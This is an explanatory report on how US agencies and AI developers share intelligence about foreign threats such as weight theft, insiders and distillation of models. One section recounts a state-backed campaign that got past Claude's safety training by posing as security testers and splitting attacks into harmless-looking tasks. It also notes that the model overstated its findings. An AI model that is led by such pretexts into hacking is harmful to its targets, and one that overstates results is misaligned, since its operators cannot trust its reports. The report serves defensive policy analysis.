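# Government-industry intelligence sharing on AI security threats: models, benefits and risks

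## What is shared, and which foreign threats it concerns

Government-industry intelligence sharing on AI security threats is the exchange of information between government agencies and AI developers about who is trying to steal, copy or misuse advanced AI models. AI developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main US agencies involved are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks; and the FBI. Banks, power companies and telephone networks have traded warnings about hackers with governments for decades, but AI developers are new to the practice.

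Governments and AI developers share intelligence because each sees only part of an attack. An intelligence agency can read a foreign government's messages, run informants inside its services and track the servers its hackers rent. It learns their plans, the units assigned to them and the infrastructure they use, but it cannot routinely see inside a private company. The developer can see who logs in and from where, what users type into its models, and which employees open which files. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends sharing in both directions because companies also hold threat intelligence (analysed information about who is attacking, how and why).

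A hypothetical case shows how an agency and a company can each hold evidence that is inconclusive without the other's. An agency intercepts messages showing that a foreign military unit has orders to copy a developer's newest model and has rented forty servers in the Netherlands through a front company. The agency cannot tell whether the unit has already got in. Meanwhile, a security engineer at the developer notices that a contractor's account logged in at three in the morning from a Dutch address and read the documentation on where the company stores its models. The contractor travels often and any employee may read those pages, so the engineer closes the ticket. If either side had shared the address with the other, they would have linked the login to the unit's servers.

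### Four kinds of information

That Dutch address is an indicator, a technical trace which suggests that an attack is coming, under way or already over. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives other examples, such as a suspicious domain name, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. Software can check an indicator against millions of log entries without anyone knowing who is behind the attack, so the staff who monitor a network can use it at once. Indicators also go out of date faster than other shared intelligence, sometimes within hours, because an attacker can rent another server. AI has shortened their useful life further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked espionage group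 whose AI agents watched for security products catching its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing caught it. If an agency takes a week to approve the release of an indicator, the attacker may already have replaced the file it describes.

An attacker's methods last longer. Security staff call them tactics, techniques and procedures. They cover which tools a group favours, the order in which it works and how it delivers its malicious files. Engineers who write detection rules can use this information, as can those at AI developers who train classifiers, the automated filters that flag suspicious use of a model. Changing a method takes the attacker effort, which Johnson and colleagues count among the benefits of sharing.

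Attribution identifies the actor behind an attack, such as a military unit, a criminal group or a company. It does not block attacks by itself, but it helps investigators, lawyers and executives decide whether to close an account, warn a customer or call the FBI. They would treat a 3 a.m. login very differently if they knew a foreign army was behind it. A sound attribution can stay useful for years, since state hacking groups tend to outlive their tools. Developers may find attribution harder, though. Anthropic reports that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to its author, because AI lets one person run campaigns that once took a skilled team. This makes the other evidence an agency can provide more valuable.

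The least technical kind is strategic warning, a judgement about what a foreign state wants and what it will probably try next. It is of little use to network staff but very useful to senior managers, who set budgets and hiring rules. Some defences take so long to build that no other kind of information comes early enough. CSET expects that merely developing the option to protect some models against state hackers could take years, far longer than any indicator stays useful.

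One document can contain several of these. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* named six Chinese firms, described how they reached American models, and told developers which account behaviour to look for, such as new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start. It also included the strategic judgement that copying from American models is the core of these firms' development, rather than just a supplement to it.

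### Who may read what

Much of what an agency knows starts out classified. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) is the executive order that sets the American rules. Officials classify information as Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. To read it, a person needs a security clearance (an agency's favourable ruling on their eligibility), a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular item. A developer's head of security who holds a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret reports. She also may not repeat what she reads to the uncleared engineer who runs the login system, who may be the only person able to act on it. The order has an emergency exception for people without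 clearances, but it covers only an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland, and the copying of a company's files might not qualify.

Agencies also share the substance of secret reports through an older device, the tear line. The author writes the text below this line for wider release, leaving out whatever would reveal the source. In the invented case, the intercepted messages would stay above the line, and the text below it might be one sentence on the unit's aim and a list of forty addresses. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, requires the text below the line to be consistent with the original report. It also provides for release to bodies outside the federal government when the text helps to detect or prevent a domestic threat. When one agency asks another for such a text, the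 answer is generally due within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

The directive also lets agencies exclude certain categories of information altogether, including counterintelligence information, which is roughly what an agency knows about the operations of foreign spies. Much of what an AI developer would most like to hear, such as that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of its researchers, plausibly falls into this category.

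Most shared threat information was never classified. Security professionals handle it with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels the sender uses to tell recipients how widely they may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident responders, maintains the protocol and issued the current version in 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, for example the people in the room |
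| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation, where there is a need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where there is a need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), a company that receives an AMBER warning may pass it to clients who need it to protect themselves, but not to a rival in the same sector, unless the rival is a client or has received the same warning. A developer with an AMBER report of an attack would therefore need the sender's permission before alerting another developer facing the same attacker. The labels have no legal force and do not override freedom-of-information law. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits officials to respect the labels that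 companies put on what they submit, except where law or existing policy conflicts, so a label does not guarantee a company control over where its information ends up.

### The four threats

Foreign states and companies target AI developers in four main ways, and how much government agencies know relative to developers varies among them.

The first target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without its owner, adapt it and remove its safeguards. CSET regards the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, and says they are hard to protect because the weights must be stored on machines that serve huge numbers of strangers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that both companies are at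 or just below level three of five on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level three keeps out criminal gangs but does not reliably stop a government's hackers. The rating relies on two unnamed people, so it is a rough guide at best, but it is consistent with CSET's account. In this kind of attack, the two halves of the evidence are about equally important, as in the invented case.

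A foreign service can also recruit an employee or place its own candidate in a job. That insider opens files with a valid password, so the developer's logs may show nothing odd. An agency that watches the foreign service is more likely to notice, so companies depend on government more for this threat than for any other. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a December 2026 NSA statement that foreign intelligence services are actively targeting the labs' "models, research, and people", though the NSA gave no cases.

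Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so it requires no break-in. The technique is common and legitimate, but it becomes malicious when a rival does it at scale against the owner's terms. The rival opens accounts, often through resellers who hide where the questions come from, and collects millions of answers. Each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese firms named in the September 2026 advisory spread their requests over many providers so that no single company would notice. The pattern may become visible only when several developers share what they have seen.

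Lastly, a foreign state can use a developer's model to attack others. The developer often knows first, because the attack runs through its service.

### A documented case: the campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025 the company's investigators detected suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. Over the next ten days they traced an espionage operation that targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the group behind the operation GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

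The operators chose the targets and built a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. To get past Claude's safety training, they posed as staff of legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords, and extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

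At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later. The model often overstated its findings, and some of the passwords it reported did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

All these figures come from Anthropic alone, which acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. Anthropic did not explain why it blames the Chinese state, and its published account contains no server addresses, file fingerprints or names of victims. Another developer could learn the group's method from the account but could not use it to search its own logs for the group. Anthropic did notify authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations, so it may have passed on the missing indicators privately. There is no public record of what the authorities knew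 about the group independently, or whether they told Anthropic any of it.

The report remains useful as a description of method. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### Three flows, and one exchange that is not threat sharing

Threat information flows from government to companies, from companies to government, and between companies. The September 2026 advisory is an example of the first. It was marked TLP:CLEAR, which puts no limit on sharing, so the Chinese firms it named could also read it. Sharing in this direction raises the problem of secrecy.

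Companies also share information with government, as Anthropic did when it notified the authorities in 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a standing, voluntary route for developers to make such reports through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme for working with companies. Companies worry about their customers' privacy, their legal exposure and what else an agency might do with the material.

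Sharing between companies raises fewer concerns about secrecy and state power than sharing with government, but more about competition. CSET notes that Microsoft and OpenAI already watch for attackers together, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, can pass information among its members. Other industries exchange threat information through membership bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

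Developers also give the government early access to unreleased models for testing, which is easily confused with threat sharing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, agencies were to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Testing measures what a model could do in anybody's hands, while threat sharing concerns what particular people are already doing or planning. Even a model that passes every test is worth stealing, and the tests would not reveal whether anyone had tried. A developer can take part in either activity without the other, but the NSA and CISA have a role in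 both, and test results can help agencies judge which foreign attempts to worry about.

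## The channels between the US government and AI developers

The US government has opened or announced six channels for exchanging security information with AI developers. CISA takes reports of attacks, the NSA forms partnerships with selected companies, and the Commerce Department tests models. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, and a White House task force coordinates the government's dealings with the industry. Officials have been planning an information-sharing centre for AI security since July 2025, but it does not seem to have opened. Only some of these channels are designed to carry intelligence about foreign attackers. The NSA has the most such intelligence to share, but it has published very little about what it passes on.

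### Reporting an attack to CISA

The best-documented route is for developers to report to CISA. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which CISA published in the last week of the Biden administration, explains how a company can report an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA then does with the report. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) runs this route. According to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, the programme is open to operators of critical infrastructure and to organisations with cybersecurity expertise and insight into what attackers are doing, which would plausibly include the leading AI developers. CISA expects members to share information as well as receive it. Companies that have not joined can also send reports.

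Suppose the developer in the earlier example had reported the 3 a.m. login from a Dutch address instead of closing the ticket. Its engineer would email CISA or fill in an encrypted web form. If the company was a JCDC member and used the form, she would also email her contact there. A checklist guides her through the details:

- whether this is a confirmed attack, a failed attempt or just suspicious activity
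- how the company noticed it, with addresses, domain names, file fingerprints and times
- which model was involved, including its version, architecture and training data
- who was affected, what they lost and what the company has done about it
- whether the methods resemble those of a known group, and how confident the company is.

If someone attacked the model through its prompts, CISA also asks for the prompt and the model's answer. It accepts incomplete reports, so the engineer can file one at this stage, knowing only an address, a time and an account name.

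CISA's staff then sort the report by urgency and analyse it. They combine it with reports from other companies, check it, remove details that identify the sender and add what they know from elsewhere. At this point someone could match the Dutch address to the list of the foreign military unit's forty rented servers, but only if the intelligence agency had already given CISA that list, which the playbook does not require.

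CISA can then alert other victims, distribute ways to detect the attack, work with partners against the attacker's servers or publish a warning. It can also pass the information to companies, other American agencies and foreign partners, as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. The playbook sets no deadline for any of these steps and does not promise the developer an answer, so a company might never learn whether its report was useful.

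Reporting is voluntary, and the process is designed for unclassified material. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) exempts what companies share from freedom-of-information requests and bars regulators from using it in enforcement. But this protection covers only threat indicators and defensive measures, and CISA notes that information about AI qualifies only if it fits one of those definitions. A server address clearly qualifies, but a model's architecture and training data, which are on the checklist, may not. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise leaving those entries blank.

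CISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received from AI developers, so it is hard to tell how much they use the route. CISA has archived the press release that announced the playbook, under a general notice that archived pages may not reflect current policy, but this does not mean it has withdrawn the playbook. The agency has lost capacity, and in February 2026 it was trying to rebuild a workforce that the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described as depleted.

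The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had also dismantled the council where infrastructure companies and officials discussed threats together. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the department set up a successor 15 months later, but without the liability protections that companies had valued most in the old one.

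### The AI-ISAC, still a plan

A developer that reports to CISA relies on the agency to warn other companies. In many industries, companies can also warn one another through an ISAC. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI security, the AI-ISAC. It assigned the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

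Under the plan, the centre would share threat information and intelligence about AI security across critical infrastructure sectors. That clearly covers a bank under attack from AI-written malware, but it is less clear how much the centre would help a developer trying to stop a foreign state from copying its model weights. Cybersecurity Dive expects AI companies to use the centre to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses. In that arrangement, developers would supply at least as much information as they received.

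Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told an industry conference on 3 February 2026 that agencies were circulating a memo with several options for setting up the centre, and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen thought it most important to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. He did not want to duplicate the work of private groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose *The AI Security Landscape* calls for strengthening existing channels. He also worried that the industry would feel it had to build a separate centre if the government got this one wrong.

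These concerns are reasonable, but they had already taken up six months. Officials seem to have announced nothing further about the centre, and by December 2026 more than sixteen months had passed since the action plan. They have not publicly settled the centre's membership rules, its funding or whether it would handle classified material.

### The NSA's partnerships

CISA and an ISAC depend largely on what companies have noticed, but the NSA can add what it has learned by spying on the attackers. It announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, wanted the centre to be the NSA's focal point for applying foreign intelligence to AI security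 and to work closely with American industry.

The AI Security Center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's main office for working with companies. By September 2024, that office had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies. Its head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that month that her team was also forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. The NSA was building these relationships well before the presidential orders of 2026. It has since renamed the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the work as defending the country's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies.

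Much of the centre's public output is advice for a general audience, such as the guidance on protecting training data that the NSA and its partners released in May 2025. It shows little about what the centre tells developers in private.

On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the centre a more specific task in a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). Section 4(c) orders the NSA's director, the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of defence and energy to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (Government Executive, 2026) notes that the White House had accused China of such distillation two months earlier.

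The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

For some threats, the help with vetting could be more useful than the intelligence reports. If a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service, the government might have the name on file. The memorandum does not explain how the vetting would work or what an agency could tell an employer about a candidate.

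Section 4(c) requires the agencies to develop partnerships but does not require them to share intelligence. They could comply by running joint exercises and inspecting data centres, without passing on any reports about foreign spies. The section does not specify which companies qualify or create a new way to give their staff security clearances. The memorandum also leaves existing legal authorities unchanged, so the usual rules on clearances and tear lines still apply to anything the NSA wants to share.

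#### What NSM-25 had ordered

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. Judging by the Biden White House's own summary, NSM-25 was firmer on sharing intelligence. It made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top-tier priority for intelligence collection and directed agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information to help them protect their work. Counterintelligence information, which agencies may leave out of tear-line reports, would normally include a warning about a planted employee.

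NSPM-11 also sets an intelligence collection priority, but it covers foreign AI itself, meaning the technology, its uses and the policies behind it, where these threaten the United States. The State Department is to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, but that section does not mention developers. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may cover what the public text leaves out.

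The public wording has changed from an instruction to share to permission to do so, which gives a developer a weaker basis for objecting if an agency withholds something. This does not mean that the Trump administration opposes sharing. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, criticises NSM-25 for imposing "ideological mandates" on the use of AI and for making the military dependent on single suppliers, but neither complaint concerns threat intelligence. NSPM-11 also lists threat intelligence sharing among the possible grounds for temporarily keeping a contract that an agency would otherwise have to end.

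#### What the partnerships have delivered

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of partners or an account of what they have shared under section 4(c). Some secrecy is to be expected, because a company may not want its rivals or customers to know that it works with the NSA, and a list of partners would be useful to foreign intelligence services. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the partnerships are active.

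The available evidence is indirect. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that many conversations were under way with industry, especially with the companies that make frontier models (the most capable of their time). Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he was talking mainly about the agency's wish to use those models. He named no companies. Such discussions can build the personal contacts later used to share warnings, but they do not show that warnings were already being shared.

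In September, within the 120 days, the NSA, with the FBI and CISA, published its advisory on Chinese distillation, which addressed the only threat named in section 4(c). But the advisory was public, so developers could read it without a partnership.

The clearest evidence of a channel is the NSA's December statement about foreign services targeting the labs. Responding to reports that it was slowing down technological progress, the agency said that it was working with the labs against that threat. Lotz quotes the agency as saying that the collaboration lets American companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". The statement confirms that the NSA works with AI developers on foreign espionage, which the presidential orders alone cannot establish. It is weak evidence that the channel works well, because the agency issued it to defend itself against criticism and did not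 identify the labs, the information exchanged or any attack that the work had stopped.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to address a different problem. The newest models can find security flaws in software at a scale human researchers cannot match, and criminals or foreign states could use these models to find the same flaws before anyone has fixed them.

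Under the White House order, the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily. Members coordinate their searches so that they do not all scan the same programs. They then confirm that each suspected flaw is real, decide which ones need fixing first, and distribute the patches (corrected pieces of software). Without coordination, two developers' models might find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use to store records. The program's maintainers might then get two reports in different formats and be slow to fix the flaw, while another program that nobody has scanned stays open to attack.

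The White House announced the group in mid-July, about two weeks after the order's 30-day deadline. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the members included developers of open-source models but did not say which companies had joined. The government has apparently not published how many flaws the group has found or fixed. It has good reason to be careful with details, because a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but a total would reveal little.

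A vulnerability report describes a weakness in a program and need not include anything about who might exploit it. The clearinghouse can still help a developer defend against foreign states, because when the developer patches its own systems, it closes one route to the model weights. The clearinghouse doesn't help against insiders or distillation, because neither requires a software flaw.

### CAISI's testing agreements

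CAISI works with developers under written agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a copy of the official announcement, says they are for evaluating models before release and researching AI security. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which CIO Dive identifies as those with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its agreements cover five of the leading developers. It continues to assess models after their release.

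A developer that gives CAISI access to a model learns something about what the model can do, which is useful for security. If tests show that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, its developer knows that foreign states will want to steal or misuse it, and can tighten protection before release. But the published descriptions of the agreements cover evaluation and research, and contain no sign that developers regularly receive intelligence about attackers.

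The executive order of 2 June adds a small flow of information from the government to developers. It instructs agencies to share their classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers "as appropriate". A developer could learn how dangerous the government considers its model, which is a kind of strategic warning, but not who was targeting it. In August, Defense One found that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the wider scheme for early access to models was fully operating.

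### The Super Intelligence Force, without CISA

Because many agencies approach the same few companies, they need to coordinate, which they are asked to do "when practicable" under NSPM-11. On 4 October 2026, the day after the deadline for the NSA partnerships, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force's job is to coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

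The task force's leadership is an unusual mix of intelligence and regulatory authority. The director of national intelligence oversees the agencies that collect secrets about foreign attackers, and could press them to release more. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate and sue the companies that would receive this information. A developer might hesitate to tell the task force about a security failure if one of its leaders could penalise the developer for poor security, even if the task force never used the information that way.

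So far the task force has mostly set itself questions to answer. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and control of and accountability for models. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of the meeting, notes that the law protecting such reports was about to expire.

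Those reports would come from the victims of attacks, and could help a developer whose model an attacker had used if someone passed the details on. A bank, for example, may see only thousands of well-written fraudulent emails, while the developer can look for the account that produced them. Nothing published about the task force describes how the bank's report would reach the developer.

CISA would be the obvious agency to make that connection, but it was not on the task force when Trump announced it. It was still absent a month later, when *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' concern that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA already takes AI incident reports through the JCDC, and its parent department was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. Leaving CISA out could create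 a second set of contacts with the same companies, the duplication Andersen had hoped to avoid.

CISA may still have a part in the work despite its absence from public discussion. The June order also gives it a say in the clearinghouse, and it signed the September advisory. But in 2026 the White House has given most of the new tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the director of national intelligence. This could give developers better access to secret intelligence. It also means that more of their contact with government would be with intelligence agencies, and less with CISA, whose job is to help companies defend themselves.

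### Which channels carry intelligence about foreign actors

The Dutch address example shows how little these channels overlap. Of the six, the NSA's partnerships are the natural way to get the list of forty servers to the developer, and the developer can report the login to CISA. But nobody can connect the login to the list unless the NSA shares the list with CISA or the company. The clearinghouse would have no reason to handle the list or the login, since the intruder used a valid account and no software flaw. CAISI's testers would not see the login. The AI-ISAC could have warned other developers, but it does not seem to exist yet.

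The NSA's partnerships and CISA's reporting route are the two working channels meant to carry information about foreign attackers. The AI-ISAC would be a third. CISA's route also takes reports of software vulnerabilities, and the clearinghouse is the only channel devoted entirely to them. CAISI's agreements concern what models can do, and the Super Intelligence Force deals with coordination and policy.

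Most of this structure could also change quickly. The 2015 Act is a law, but the action plan, the executive order and NSPM-11 are presidential documents, which a president can replace without asking Congress. NSM-25, for example, lasted about nineteen months.

| Channel | Run by | Open to | What flows, and at what level | Known activity by December 2026 | Covers foreign actors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
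| CISA's reporting route (2025 playbook) | CISA, through the JCDC | JCDC members; others may report | Incidents and flaws to CISA, warnings back; unclassified | Procedure published; use by AI developers unknown | Yes, along with software flaws |
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | Undecided | Threat information among companies and government; level undecided | Draft memo in February 2026; no known launch | Intended to |
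| NSA AI Security Center partnerships | NSA, with the intelligence director and the defence and energy departments | Willing companies | Threat intelligence, vetting help, joint exercises; level not specified | NSA confirms work with labs; partners and results not public | Yes |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | AI developers and infrastructure operators | Software flaws and patches; level not specified | Set up in July 2026; results not public | No, software flaws only |
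| CAISI agreements | Commerce Department | Five developers known | Model access to CAISI, for testing and research | New agreements in May 2026 | Not as far as is known |
| Super Intelligence Force | Intelligence director and Federal Trade Commission chairman | Government body that consults companies | Policy advice and coordination | Charter adopted in October 2026; report commissioned | Not directly |

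## How warnings about Chinese distillation of American models were shared

The public can follow one set of warnings from developers to government and back. American developers themselves noticed that Chinese AI companies had been training their models on American models' answers. They told Congress and the public in February 2026 and were comparing evidence by April. The White House then promised to share what it knew, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a detailed warning.

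### What the developers knew

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and came close to the best American models of the time. OpenAI soon began raising concerns privately. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI and its partner Microsoft also began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission.

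OpenAI took its accusations to Congress more than a year later, in a memo to the House select committee on China dated 12 February 2026. Its internal review had found that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees used outside routing services to reach OpenAI's models and hide where the requests came from. The employees had also written code to collect the models' answers automatically. OpenAI admitted that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to block the users responsible.

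On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own findings in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). TechInformed reports that one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts was designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Distillers want the reasoning because a model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

Anthropic published the fullest account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

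| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence that linked it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
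| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, made about 1% of the requests, but these may have been more useful than their number suggests. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error.

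A single request from one of these campaigns can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

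Anthropic named those responsible with high confidence and, as far as its account shows, without the government's help, although agencies are usually better placed than companies to identify attackers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed its findings. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, and the company had an interest in the conclusion because it used the findings to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it has long supported.

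Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a warning about which models MiniMax was targeting would have been out of date the next day.

### Sharing between competitors

In its February account, Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities". It did not name the authorities or describe what they did with the material. Six weeks later, and more than 14 months after R1's release, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation.

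Competing developers have a reason to share warnings, because a company distilling their models can spread its questions among them. To get a million answers, for example, it could open a thousand accounts with each of four American developers and ask 250 questions from each account, so that each account looks like one busy customer. A developer might still find the pattern in its own quarter of the traffic, but it would have a much better chance if another developer had already flagged the same payment cards or network addresses.

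Shared indicators can also mislead developers. The resellers that Anthropic investigated mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A developer that blocked every account using a flagged address could cut off people who bought access from a reseller and have no connection to a Chinese AI company. To avoid this, it would need to compare the accounts' behaviour as well as their addresses.

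The exchange was also limited. Bloomberg found that companies held back because they were unsure what competition law let them tell one another, according to *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security analysis by a campaigner for clearer legal guidance.

### The White House memo of April 2026

On 23 April, ten weeks after OpenAI's memo to Congress, the government responded with NSTM-4, a memo to the heads of federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale.

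According to Just Security, Kratsios promised that the administration would tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". He said it would also help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

NSTM-4's promise to name actors matters most for intelligence sharing. Developers already had plenty of indicators for blocking particular accounts, but they were less likely to know who ran the resellers or which Chinese companies were buying from them. On distillation, NSTM-4 is also firmer than NSPM-11, which followed in June and only permits such sharing. But NSTM-4 is a policy statement without the force of an executive order, as The Next Web pointed out, so a developer could have done little if an agency had ignored it.

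The government's public warnings still lagged behind the companies'. The memo named no Chinese company, Defense One (2026) reported. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three that Anthropic had named two months earlier, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Officials may have known far more and kept it secret. They also had a diplomatic reason for restraint, because the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted.

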